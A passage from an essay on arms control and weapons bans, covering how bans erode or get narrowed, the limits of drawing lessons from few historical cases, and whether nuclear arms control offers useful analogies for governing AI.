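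States can also redefine what a ban covers. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets still stands, but American military lawyers approved hollow-tipped sniper ammunition in 1990, reasoning that the tip was hollow to improve accuracy, not to make the bullet expand. Trabucco, a scholar of military law, cites the expanding-bullet rule as an example of how fragile humanitarian law is when enforcement is weak, and contrasts it with the chemical weapons ban, which is supported by institutions and a taboo. Exceptions can also narrow a ban, as they did with Europe's ban on live facial recognition.

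Conditions can weaken while the written rule stays the same. A reviewer may accept weaker evidence each year, or agencies may stop referring cases, as they could with the American panel on dangerous pathogens. States can also work around a limit. SALT II capped missile launchers but allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to grow by 40%.

Officials can tighten a condition as easily as they can relax it, often without a new treaty. Bans are slower to change in either direction. This protects them from gradual neglect, but it also leaves a dissatisfied government with little choice except to break the ban or leave the treaty.

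### What past cases cannot tell

There are too few cases to separate all these causes. Even if each of Watts's six criteria had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, more than twice the number of technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's study. The cases also influenced one another. The cluster munitions campaign copied the landmine campaign and shared many of its staff, so the two treaties are not independent evidence that bans work.

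Most of the record omits campaigns that never began. If campaigners took up only the ten of 100 dangerous technologies that looked easiest to ban, and succeeded with five, their 50% success rate would be almost no guide to their chances with the other 90. Carpenter's work on neglected causes partly fills this gap by examining why campaigns don't start, but it cannot show what they would have achieved.

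New technologies differ from older weapons, which adds to the uncertainty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Critics of the analogy note that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and is developed in large part by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid policies that failed and lets them consider ambitious proposals. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but those proposals may still not work.

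An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, says arms control research can help people think about what inspectors could observe in AI development and what secrets they might learn. But some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it could not escape destruction in a war. A government that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may see no comparable reason to hold back.
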